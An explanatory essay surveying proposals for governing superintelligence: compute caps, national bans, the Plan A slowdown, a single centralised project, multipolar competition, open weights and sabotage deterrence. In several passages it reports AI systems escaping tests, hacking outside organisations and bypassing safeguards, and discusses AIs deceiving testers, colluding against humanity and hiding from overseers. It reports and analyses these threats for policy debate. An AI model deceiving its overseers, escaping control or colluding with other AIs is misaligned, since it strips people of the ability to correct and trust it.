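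An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), suggested banning any AI system developed with more than an agreed amount of compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI. States would also negotiate an international agency to enforce the cap, prepare emergency plans and protect whistleblowers. A cap is much easier to apply than a ban on "superintelligence", because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can predict how intelligent an unfinished model will be. But AI would still improve under a fixed cap, as Finke notes, so states would have to keep lowering it.

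Some legislators would start with national law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented one that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban differs from the Future of Life Institute's position. It makes sense if people should never build superintelligence, or if one doubts that anyone could be trusted to announce that it had become safe.

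### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has worked out a worldwide limit in far more detail than anyone else, and its version is in some ways the least like a ban. Kokotajlo's group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they will do. In the story, companies left to themselves would build superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

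On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo set this plan beside four others, ordered roughly by how much they would slow AI down:

| Plan | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| D | Race as fast as possible |
| C | Slow down by a few months, while staying ahead of China |
| B | Slow down a little more and hold China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Make a deal with China that both sides can check, and advance slowly and openly |
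| S | Make a deal to shut it all down |

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes its steps. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down nearly all the existing ones, and move the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. They then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs spend the next few years working on alignment inside data centres they cannot leave, while people and other AIs watch them. If alignment proves harder than expected, the pause can continue.

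Plan A has no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can see what the others are doing because companies must publish how they train their models. Companies may keep the finished models' weights and their customers' conversations secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains why openness could replace a central authority. A world regulator would either hold secrets, which makes it hard for outsiders to check its decisions, or know so little that it could only set crude limits on compute. If the research is public, national regulators can compare their rules and negotiate until the rules match, and independent scientists can tell regulators when they have missed something.

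Openness also helps other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants. He argues that even ten AI companies could easily become a monopoly if they were all in one country whose government could nationalise them. So Plan A fits the case for one global authority only in that all states accept the same binding limit. Otherwise it is closer to the case for many systems.

Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two rather than simply stopping, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. First, treaties fall apart, like the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Second, a country might hide a small share of its chips, perhaps 1.5%, and slowly build a dangerous AI with them. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, until a modest university computer can do what once took a data centre the size of a city. The plan's team estimates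 a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If that rate stayed constant, a treaty would have only a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years, so a halt of several decades would need an unusually durable treaty.

Plan A depends on AIs as capable as the best human experts doing honest research on how to make their successors safe. Kokotajlo says that if only humans did the work, even a decade would probably not be enough. Anyone who thinks those AIs might deceive their supervisors will prefer to stop earlier, even under a shaky treaty. The underlying disagreement is about whether governments or AIs would be less trustworthy over ten years, and neither side has much evidence.

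The plan's supporters give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of being adopted. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments do adopt it. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives one co-author's estimates of the chance of a great future: 95% if governments carry out the ten-year plan well, 50% under a crude slowdown that only caps compute, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% applies only if the plan holds, and the same team thinks a deal is as likely as not to fail or degrade. These are guesses by people who know the subject, useful mostly for showing that they believe the quality of a slowdown matters more than its length.

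Forethought, a research group, has identified a serious problem with the plan, which its researcher Tom Davidson calls dry tinder. The world keeps building data centres while the deal lasts, so if the deal collapses, companies resume the race with far more compute than before. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute would make research about three times faster, and a hundred times would make it about ten times faster, which might shorten a year-long race to superintelligence to five weeks. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if an AI takeover were 99% likely anyway, a faster race could hardly raise the risk. But if the risk were only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented a sudden explosion of progress, a failed deal could be much more dangerous than no deal.

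The AI Futures Project's answer is to ensure that the new data centres don't survive if the deal collapses. In the scenario, America builds its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. Neither could defend them from the other, so if relations broke down, each would destroy its machines as it left, and both would return to roughly the amount of compute they had at the start. The arrangement is clever because it relies on the two countries' distrust rather than their goodwill. But it requires both governments to put some of the most valuable property in the world where a rival could seize or bomb it, and to destroy that property as planned during a crisis.

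Plan A is a slowdown only compared with what its supporters expect otherwise. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend". The plan's transparency may keep any company or president from controlling all the AIs, but it leaves a government whose citizens neither work nor pay much tax, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about in their account of gradual disempowerment. Around 2040, once people are confident that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy. A plan to spread power among many countries might therefore end in something very like Bostrom's minimal machine singleton.

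### One project that builds for everyone

A ban that lasts only until superintelligence is safe leaves open who will make it safe and who may build it afterwards. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, concluded that the Future of Life Institute's call would lead to a global body that builds the technology it forbids to everyone else, with sole control held by a consortium of governments that already have armies and police forces. To Ball this sounded like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", as the Marketing AI Institute reports. Plan A avoids this objection by having several companies in several countries build it. Others think a single project would be the best way to build it.

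Many of these proposals take CERN as their model, the laboratory near Geneva where European governments pool their money for physics experiments that few could afford alone. The phrase "CERN for AI" can mislead, because CERN has no power to stop anyone else from doing physics. A shared AI laboratory, like the network that Bengio proposes, could exist alongside OpenAI and its rivals and would not end the race. To end it, the member states would also have to forbid the most advanced work everywhere else. An exclusive consortium therefore needs a worldwide limit, with the problems of enforcing it, and an agreement on who runs the laboratory and owns what it makes.

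The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear work in every country. The Soviet Union refused, and the arms race went ahead. Guerreschi, who leads the small Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, hopes to persuade President Trump to lead a similar treaty together with China. Distrust between the two leading powers was the obstacle then and is again now, though the earlier failure doesn't prove that a second attempt would fail.

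The staff of a single project with no competitors could stop when something looked wrong without handing the lead to someone more reckless. Bostrom likewise thought any singleton could end arms races. Safety researchers who now work for rival companies could share everything they know and try several approaches at once. There would also be fewer places from which to steal a model, and the project could afford to guard them properly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that private companies may be unable to keep their models from a determined state without government help.

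Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the United States should centralise AI development. She asks how the government could make such a project less dangerous if it did, which a congressional advisory commission had urged in 2024 when it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. She proposes seven features:

- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership quickly, and have a protected way to dissent.
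- Development stops at risk thresholds fixed in advance, and both the staff and the leadership can call an emergency pause.
- A board of technical experts has legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or refuse major steps such as training a new model.
- Auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division follows rival programmes and plans for crises, including theft, military threats and a seizure of power from within.
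- Engineers develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the project's leaders decide that they need one.
- The board sets limits on how far AI may take over the project's own research.

Under the proposal, staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the compute behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any listed capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to get urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to arrive from nine and a half hours to less than one.

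She also wants the project's leaders to remain willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A government that has bought up most of the country's chips to beat China will find it hard to announce that the project was a mistake. The list also shows that a single project loses the scrutiny of competitors. Rival companies have their own reasons to expose each other's faults, while a single project would have to create and pay its own critics, and then listen to them.

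### Forethought's case against centralising

Forethought's researchers have looked more closely than most at whether a single project would bring these gains. In what they call a rough research note, they compare one Western AGI project with several, looking at racing, information security and the concentration of power.

A single project would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project should therefore be compared with several well-regulated companies, not unregulated ones. Forethought's researchers think such regulation is fairly feasible,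 but admit they could be wrong, since good regulation is difficult and the field is very young.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, though Forethought's researchers' best guess is that the race would become more intense. Pooling all Western chips in one project might extend the American lead, which would let the United States slow down more safely at the crucial moment. Speeding up now might therefore reduce racing later. But China might centralise too, and do it more efficiently, while the American project could lose time to bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And if the US government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find pausing politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

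The security benefit of a single project is also uncertain. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money and more help from the state, but it would also be a far more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Some weaknesses depend on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a single project larger than all the separate companies combined could have more to attack. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought's researchers conclude that a single project would make a model harder to steal but increase the motive to steal it. The added difficulty would probably help more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to succeed and a strong reason to try.

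The researchers' deciding concern is how much power a single project would have. It would have no Western rival able to expose its misconduct, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to others. It would also be closer to the government, because there is only one president to deal with. In the worst case, a small group could use it to take permanent control. Designers could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting its legal powers. But the project would sell good products only as long as the policy lasted, while companies have to do so to avoid bankruptcy. The researchers had not seen a plan that would stop such a project from ignoring its own rules once it became extremely powerful.

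They therefore guess that centralising would do more harm than good, and stress how uncertain they are. Their firmest advice is not to be very confident that centralising would be good. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Some of the versions they like combine the two arrangements. A central project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or several companies might need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable AI.

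They also reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable and that people should therefore shape it early. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but a second company can still make money as long as the market is worth more than twice the cost of training a model. A leader that improved itself quickly might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but governments could require it to sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models. A government that wants to be involved in AI can contract with several companies, as it does for weapons.

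The Forethought researchers' conclusion depends a good deal on their estimate that misalignment is less than 10% likely to cause doom. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of tyranny to avoid it, although Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic about misalignment than they are and still opposes a monopoly. If the project were worldwide, with China as a full partner, the US and China would have much less reason to race or to steal from each other, and two of Forethought's biggest uncertainties would shrink. But a worldwide project would have no outside competitor, which would worsen the problem that worries the researchers most.

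### What leaders asked for at the United Nations

Most of the leaders who spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 asked for much less than a ban or a shared project. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland's office. It refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed safeguards in tests and exploited vulnerabilities. According to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), the signatories want international cooperation to keep AI under human control and would explore creating a body to set and enforce standards.

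Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries joined the call, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The United States and China did not join, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted, and nearly all the most advanced developers are in those two countries. The countries that joined still have some influence. They include the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that builds the machines for making the most advanced chips.

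On 22 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He also asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Trump told the same assembly that the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted stronger oversight, but he also wanted every region to have its own computing power and models and to be able to inspect the systems it uses. His speech could be used to argue for many systems as easily as for one authority.

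The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. That summer AI agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran. All three men called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Governments would learn more from common tests about what companies were building, but the tests alone would not stop anyone from building it.

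Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but asked for firmer measures. He wants every country to require a license before companies develop an AI system and another before they release it, and to make companies liable for harm, with criminal penalties for executives. He also wants countries to halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. A government could pass any of these laws without waiting for a treaty. The ban on market access might matter most for countries without a leading AI company, because it would let them pressure American developers without the US government's consent.

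## The case for many competing systems

Macron's wish for every region to have its own AI models also appeals to some people who fear losing control of AI. They argue that rival systems could stop one that goes wrong, that a mistake in one place would not have to ruin everything, and that people could abandon an AI whose values they disliked. Some add that no single AI has to dominate, so nobody needs to race to build a good dominant AI before someone else builds a bad one.

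### Rivals that can resist

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, contrasts two visions of a safe future with powerful AI. In the "Singleton" future, which is narrower than Bostrom's idea of a singleton, the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI, finish first, and design it so well that it serves humanity. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and people are safe because no attacker is much stronger than everyone else. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the Plural future but still prefers it, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

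That last point is weaker since the escapes of July 2026, in which AI systems hacked outside organisations, because the fear no longer rests only on hypotheticals. Naam can still argue that no AI has done anything like what dictators have done. But history also has no example of a plural society that contained anything smarter than people.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how others might resist the most powerful AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that nobody in the story seems to have built good defences against disease, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by then. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second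 strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immunity by one and a half. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a patient who would have infected 15 others would infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. He still expects such an attack to harm people, but thinks an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably half fail.

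Buterin's defence has three conditions. The world's police and armed forces must not all depend on the attacking AI. The attacker must be unable to hack every defence at once. Buterin thinks this is achievable if software developers have AIs that find the flaws before release. The attacker must also be unable to persuade people that they need no defences. To prevent this, he wants everyone to have a personal AI, so that a superhuman persuader would face people helped by AIs only slightly less capable than itself.

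Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that in this ending nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal analyst would not exist. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought one of them might do better by siding with people, who could offer it 80% of all future resources instead of a third. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce such a deal with a superintelligence or check that it meant to keep its word.

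This is the main weakness of the balance of power, which needs either a strong AI that is really on people's side or a reason why the other AIs can't trust each other. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* suggests such a reason: an AI that tried to dominate might provoke the others to destroy it, so each would stay small and inconspicuous, even if none of them cared about people. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds that one AI might protect humanity only because its rivals had more to gain from our extinction than it did. Both are possible, but AIs that hid from each other would also be hiding from their human overseers, and people would survive only as long as their survival served some AI's interests.

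### Backups and first strikes

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, argues in its post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that an accident at a single project could be a catastrophe for everyone, and that every spy and extortionist would know to target it. The project would also have fewer people trying to break its systems than a whole industry has, so it would be more likely to miss an AI that was deceiving its testers.

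The post takes seL4, the core of a very secure operating system, as a model. Each component of a system built on seL4 can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use. If an attacker took over the camera software in a drone, that alone would not give them control of the engines. This is a good model for building AI, but it supports separation more than competition. A single project could build its AIs this way, while rival companies might give their agents every permission a customer was willing to grant.

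Whether extra systems make the world safer depends on how they fail. A second generator makes a hospital safer because either one can keep the lights on, but a second laboratory that stores smallpox adds risk because a leak from either one could start an outbreak. Adding an AI that could permanently escape control is more like adding the laboratory, unless the other AIs can contain it. Backups also help less if they share the same faults, as AIs built in similar ways might.

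The post makes a stronger argument that competing projects could reduce the risk of war. Several governments own weapons that could destroy civilisation. If one of them believed that a rival's AI project was about to dominate it permanently, it might attack while it still could, even if the project was nowhere near succeeding. Governments would have less reason to panic if several projects were evenly matched, but there would be more occasions for panic, since any small lead could look like the start of a decisive one. Foresight's post itself lists the constant risk of takeover attempts among the dangers of a multipolar world.

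Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks states have good reasons not to make such an attempt. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that nobody can be confident of winning a conflict between AIs, because nobody knows what rivals have built in secret. Winning may also be worth less than it seems. Suppose two powers each hold half the world's resources, AI could multiply the total by a thousand, and each doubling of a power's resources is worth about the same to it. A power that shares the gains equally gets about ten doublings. Taking 90% of the total instead would add less than one more. On these assumptions, a bid for dominance is worth making only if the chance of ending up no richer than today is below about 8%.

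But states care about safety as well as wealth. A country that expects its neighbour to spend its new wealth on an invasion will still want 90%. Drexler accepts this and says cooperation would also need working defences and ways to check that nobody is preparing to attack.

### The power to choose and to correct

Even a kind AI could be a dictator. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, criticises a possibility that Amodei has raised very tentatively, in which AIs give people resources according to what the AIs think worth rewarding. The essay compares this to parents looking after children. It argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. It accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but notes that there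 were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and that in hindsight the threat did not justify the freedoms people lost.

Wu imagines a well-meaning AI that is asked to make people happy and decides to keep them all on drugs. Nobody can undo this if that AI runs the world, but if it is one of several AIs with limited powers, the others can stop it and help repair the damage. Foresight's post raises a similar concern about the people in charge of a single project, who might permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Leading such a project would also be so valuable that ruthless people would fight hardest for the position.

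Having many systems might also make it easier to learn from mistakes. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that anyone in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, without seeing anything like it first. Developers learned from earlier models and their faults. In a world with many AIs, a flawed one need not be a disaster, because better ones will soon replace it. This argument is strong as long as people can try again after each failure, but those who fear an AI takeover doubt that they could.

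The freedom to choose is also worth less if competition removes the alternatives. Customers who want a human to decide on their loan won't have that option if every bank that employs human loan officers has gone out of business. Nor does diversity among countries guarantee freedom within them. A dictatorship with its own powerful AI adds to the variety of values in the world, but its people may find it harder than ever to leave or rebel.

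### Whether one AI has to dominate

Arguing that several AIs would be better makes little sense if one will inevitably dominate. In a student dissertation, Wu responds to four arguments that one will, most of them from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

| Argument for a dominant AI | Wu's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI with a decisive lead would use it, because power helps with most goals | An AI with several goals might not want to, and might never get such a lead |
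| AIs avoid the waste of human organisations, so the leader would pull far ahead | Progress may be slow enough for others to catch up, perhaps in secret |
| AIs keep secrets well, and rivals who copy the leader lose time changing their methods | Rivals can make their own discoveries while the leader runs into diminishing returns |
| One breakthrough could be decisive, as guns and ships were for European conquerors | Rivals know the same science, and only need to block the leader |

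Wu's best example is nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. It takes time to turn a breakthrough into power, and rivals can use that time to prepare.

These answers show only that dominance isn't certain, not that it is unlikely. Wu was also writing in 2022, before AI did much AI research. If AI made the same work ten times faster, the seven years from the discovery of fission to the atomic bomb would shrink to about eight months, which is close to America's lead of about seven months over China in AI.

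A more useful test comes from Millidge, who argues that a leader can pull away only if it can double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. He notes that training a new model takes three to six months, so a leader seven months ahead has time for only one or two new generations. He also thinks the returns on AI research are diminishing. But he admits that AIs might learn to improve without training a successor, as people do when they find better ways to think, and that the leader could then improve much faster.

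In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people don't need a dominant AI, or even a single general agent, to get the benefits of superintelligence. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. One service could translate better than any human without having goals beyond translation. Another could develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

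If a city wanted a new hospital, several AIs would propose designs and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan with the help of AI advisers. Separate systems would then do the structural calculations, order the materials and schedule the work, each with its own budget and deadline, while others monitored the results. Drexler argues that an AI has no reason to seize power to finish a limited job on time. He also thinks it would be hard for the AIs to conspire, because many would exist to criticise or compete with the others, and they would have different training and few ways to communicate.

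However, people like agents, and a manager who can hand a whole job to one AI may not bother to divide it among fifty. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* notes that Drexler says little about when people would still want agents, or about how economic power would become concentrated. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler himself expects that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". The escapes of July 2026 are also a bad sign, because they happened during tests, and a test is about as limited a job as a developer can set. Drexler's design also doesn't require many owners. One company could run every service in the hospital example, and its directors could control the city even if its AIs were perfectly safe.

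### A few AIs or very many

Millidge distinguishes an oligopoly, in which a few AIs compete, from a "fully diluted" world with an enormous number of them. People who favour many systems often switch between the two in their arguments, although different things would keep each one stable.

In an oligopoly, the weaker AIs can form a coalition against the strongest. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where a player who gets too far ahead soon has several enemies. For example, a leader with a strength of 40 can beat any one of three rivals with 20 each, but not all three together. If the leader grows by 10% a month and the rivals by 5%, it will be stronger than the coalition after about nine months, so they must notice the danger and act before then. Millidge expects oligopolies to last if growth slows as AIs get bigger. In his games, the players usually end up in two large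 alliances of nearly equal strength. Two such alliances of AIs might fight for a very long time or make peace by dividing up the world, and people might have little say in either case.

With millions of AIs, no single one would matter much. The world could deal with rogue AIs as it deals with criminals, if most AIs were well behaved and attack was not much easier than defence. Laws and markets would keep order, and a would-be dictator would have too many opponents to defeat. But competition would also favour AIs that spend nothing on helping people. They would grow faster than AIs that spend 5% of their income on it, and over time could come to own nearly everything. Even if no single ruler took over, the world's AIs might care less and less about people.

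Millidge also points out that defences good enough to stop a misaligned AI from taking over the world would prevent an aligned AI from getting rid of its misaligned rivals. Anyone who wants many systems therefore has to accept that some of them will be misaligned.

### Open weights

Open-weight models are the strongest form of wide access, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and a government can order it to. If Anthropic's Mythos had been an open-weight model, the export controls that the White House put on it could not have stopped foreigners who had already downloaded the weights from using it.

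Buterin's personal AIs depend on open weights, since he wants them to run on people's own machines and be loyal to their users. He thinks defence is hopeless only if one actor gets very far ahead, so spreading the technology helps keep defence possible. Opponents of open weights usually assume that defence is hopeless anyway, so the right people must reach superintelligence first. Kokotajlo disagrees with Buterin about much else but accepts that hostility to open source becomes riskier. Foresight's post adds that the public finds faults in AI models that their developers and hired testers have missed.

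*All Watched Over* recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers to replace giant, expensive ones, and whose movement led to the personal computer. The essay acknowledges that AI is going the other way, towards bigger and more expensive systems. This limits the power people get from open weights. A downloaded model gives someone independence, but with one machine they can't match a company that has the chips and electricity to run a million copies.

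The main objection is that open weights also help attackers, who can remove a model's safeguards and keep using it after its dangers are known. Buterin expects defenders to use the same technology well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts they will do so in time. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before people began to suffer from them. Defending against disease is even harder, because defenders have to install protections in millions of buildings, while an attacker may need only one laboratory.

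Open-weight models lag closed ones by some months, which gives defenders who have the better models a little time to prepare. But the lag also makes open models less effective at limiting the power of the leading companies. Closing the gap would protect people better against a monopoly but leave them less protected from each other. Buterin also wants to slow the development of the most advanced AI. He doesn't think openness alone justifies speeding up AI, and he suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware, though open weights would make any worldwide limit harder to enforce.

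### Many authorities with no head

People can want many AI systems and still want them to be governed by rules. Under polycentric governance, many authorities with overlapping powers make and enforce rules, and none is in charge of the rest.

Aleksei Turobov at Cambridge describes something like this without using the term. His *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. The bodies mostly wanted the same things, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, and differed over how to get them. Turobov had expected competition between the United States and China to split them into camps. He calls their rules functionally equivalent if they achieve the same result by different means.

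When several international bodies govern AI, a political dispute that stalls one doesn't have to stop the others, so no single government can block everything. Suppose a hospital in Indonesia, which belongs to APEC, ASEAN and the G20, uses an AI to decide which patients to treat first. APEC's approach would have officials consider whether the AI was suitable before the hospital used it. ASEAN's would make sure patients knew that an AI had affected the decision. The G20 offers principles that let other countries recognise Indonesia's rules without copying them.

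This works well for harms that each country can correct at its own pace, but it would do much less to prevent an irreversible loss of control. If nineteen authorities forbid a dangerous experiment and the twentieth allows it, the whole world is still exposed to the risk. Turobov's evidence also comes from what institutions write, and many of them have little power to make anyone comply. He found agreement on data protection and jobs, but the same countries might not agree to stop building something that could make them rich.

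Some supporters of decentralisation accept that it needs limits. According to *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the writer Alex Chalmers argues that decentralisation works only inside a framework that coordinates local actors, sets boundaries and steps in when things go wrong. Applied to AI, this could mean leaving most decisions to many authorities and giving a common body power over a short list of dangers. That would be a sensible compromise, but the common body would be at least a small central authority, and people who fear such an authority would want to know what would stop it from gaining more power.

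### A balance that leaves people out

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book expressing the hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. Yudkowsky worries that the AIs might cooperate so well that they act as one. The hardest objection is that even if the AIs respected each other's rights and kept each other in check forever, they could still be an unchecked government over humans. In 1800, Congress, the president and the courts restrained one another but still allowed slavery.

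People could lose their livelihoods to AI without any conspiracy. If an AI can do an accountant's work for $500 a year, no firm will pay an accountant enough to live on. Having more AI companies would not help, because competition would push the price down further. *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers the reply that rapid growth might let people earn enough to live well anyway. It concludes that if AIs are better at everything and also cost less to keep, humans will survive through benevolence rather than by competing. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment implies something similar about politics, because a government that doesn't need its people has less reason to listen to them.

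*All Watched Over* is more hopeful. It argues that an economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that humans value many things because other humans do them. People may go on paying to hear a human sing or to watch humans play football. This could keep many people employed, but only if people still had money to pay for it. If AI-run companies mostly traded with each other, as they do in Critch's story, human tastes would matter less.

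Foresight's post suggests giving everyone an AI that acts on their behalf, finds good deals, negotiates them and checks that the other side keeps its promises. Such AIs could help millions of people agree to act together, which is difficult today even when they all want the same thing. They would be most useful to people who still had something to bargain with, and couldn't do much for someone who owned nothing and whose work nobody needed.

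People would therefore have to keep some power that didn't depend on being useful, such as part ownership of AI companies or votes that a government could not ignore. A balance among AIs would not provide these by itself. Governments would have to guarantee them by law, and a country that did so alone might lose companies to places with weaker requirements.

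## The case for managing the rivalry between labs and states

A company that stops to repair its models may lose customers to one that carries on. Some people accept that several developers will keep competing, and look for ways to make the competition less dangerous. Their proposals include keeping one country far enough ahead that it has time to be careful, having states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate, and getting companies and governments to agree on a slower pace. These can be combined; Amodei, for instance, wants both a slower pace and an American lead.

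### Staying ahead

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government would give AI and data-centre companies long contracts and rank their work among the country's highest defence priorities. The commission can only advise Congress, and two years later private companies still do the frontier work in the United States.

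Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that racing ahead can reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because the leader can use part of a large lead to work on safety. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead and finds that its new model deceives its testers. It can stop for three months to repair the model and still be four months ahead. If it were only two weeks ahead, it would have to choose between repairing the model and keeping its lead.

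This works only if the leader is willing to use up its lead, and those who most want a lead tend to be the most afraid of losing it. The leader must also keep spies out, because a rival that steals the newest model erases most of the seven-month lead almost at once.

The United States currently aims to lead in AI, but without the government project. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers American technology to allies and rejects global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

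A national lead doesn't give any one company time to be careful. America may be seven months ahead of China, but if Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it. The American companies could use the country's lead to be careful only if they all slowed down together, which would require either an agreement among them or a government that made them do it. Present policy provides neither. A plan to win the race and then be careful therefore needs a way to restrain the winning country's own companies.

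### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state losing the race to build superintelligence has a strong motive to stop the leader's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that if the leading state builds a superintelligence and controls it, the losing state may be at its mercy for good, and that if the leader loses control, everyone may die, including people in the losing state.

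A state could probably sabotage a rival's AI project, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on a steady supply of electricity. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. If it looked like a bid for dominance, a bribed employee or hackers could secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, the state could openly attack the power supply or cooling systems, or as a last resort bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want states to say clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see more of what goes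 on inside them.

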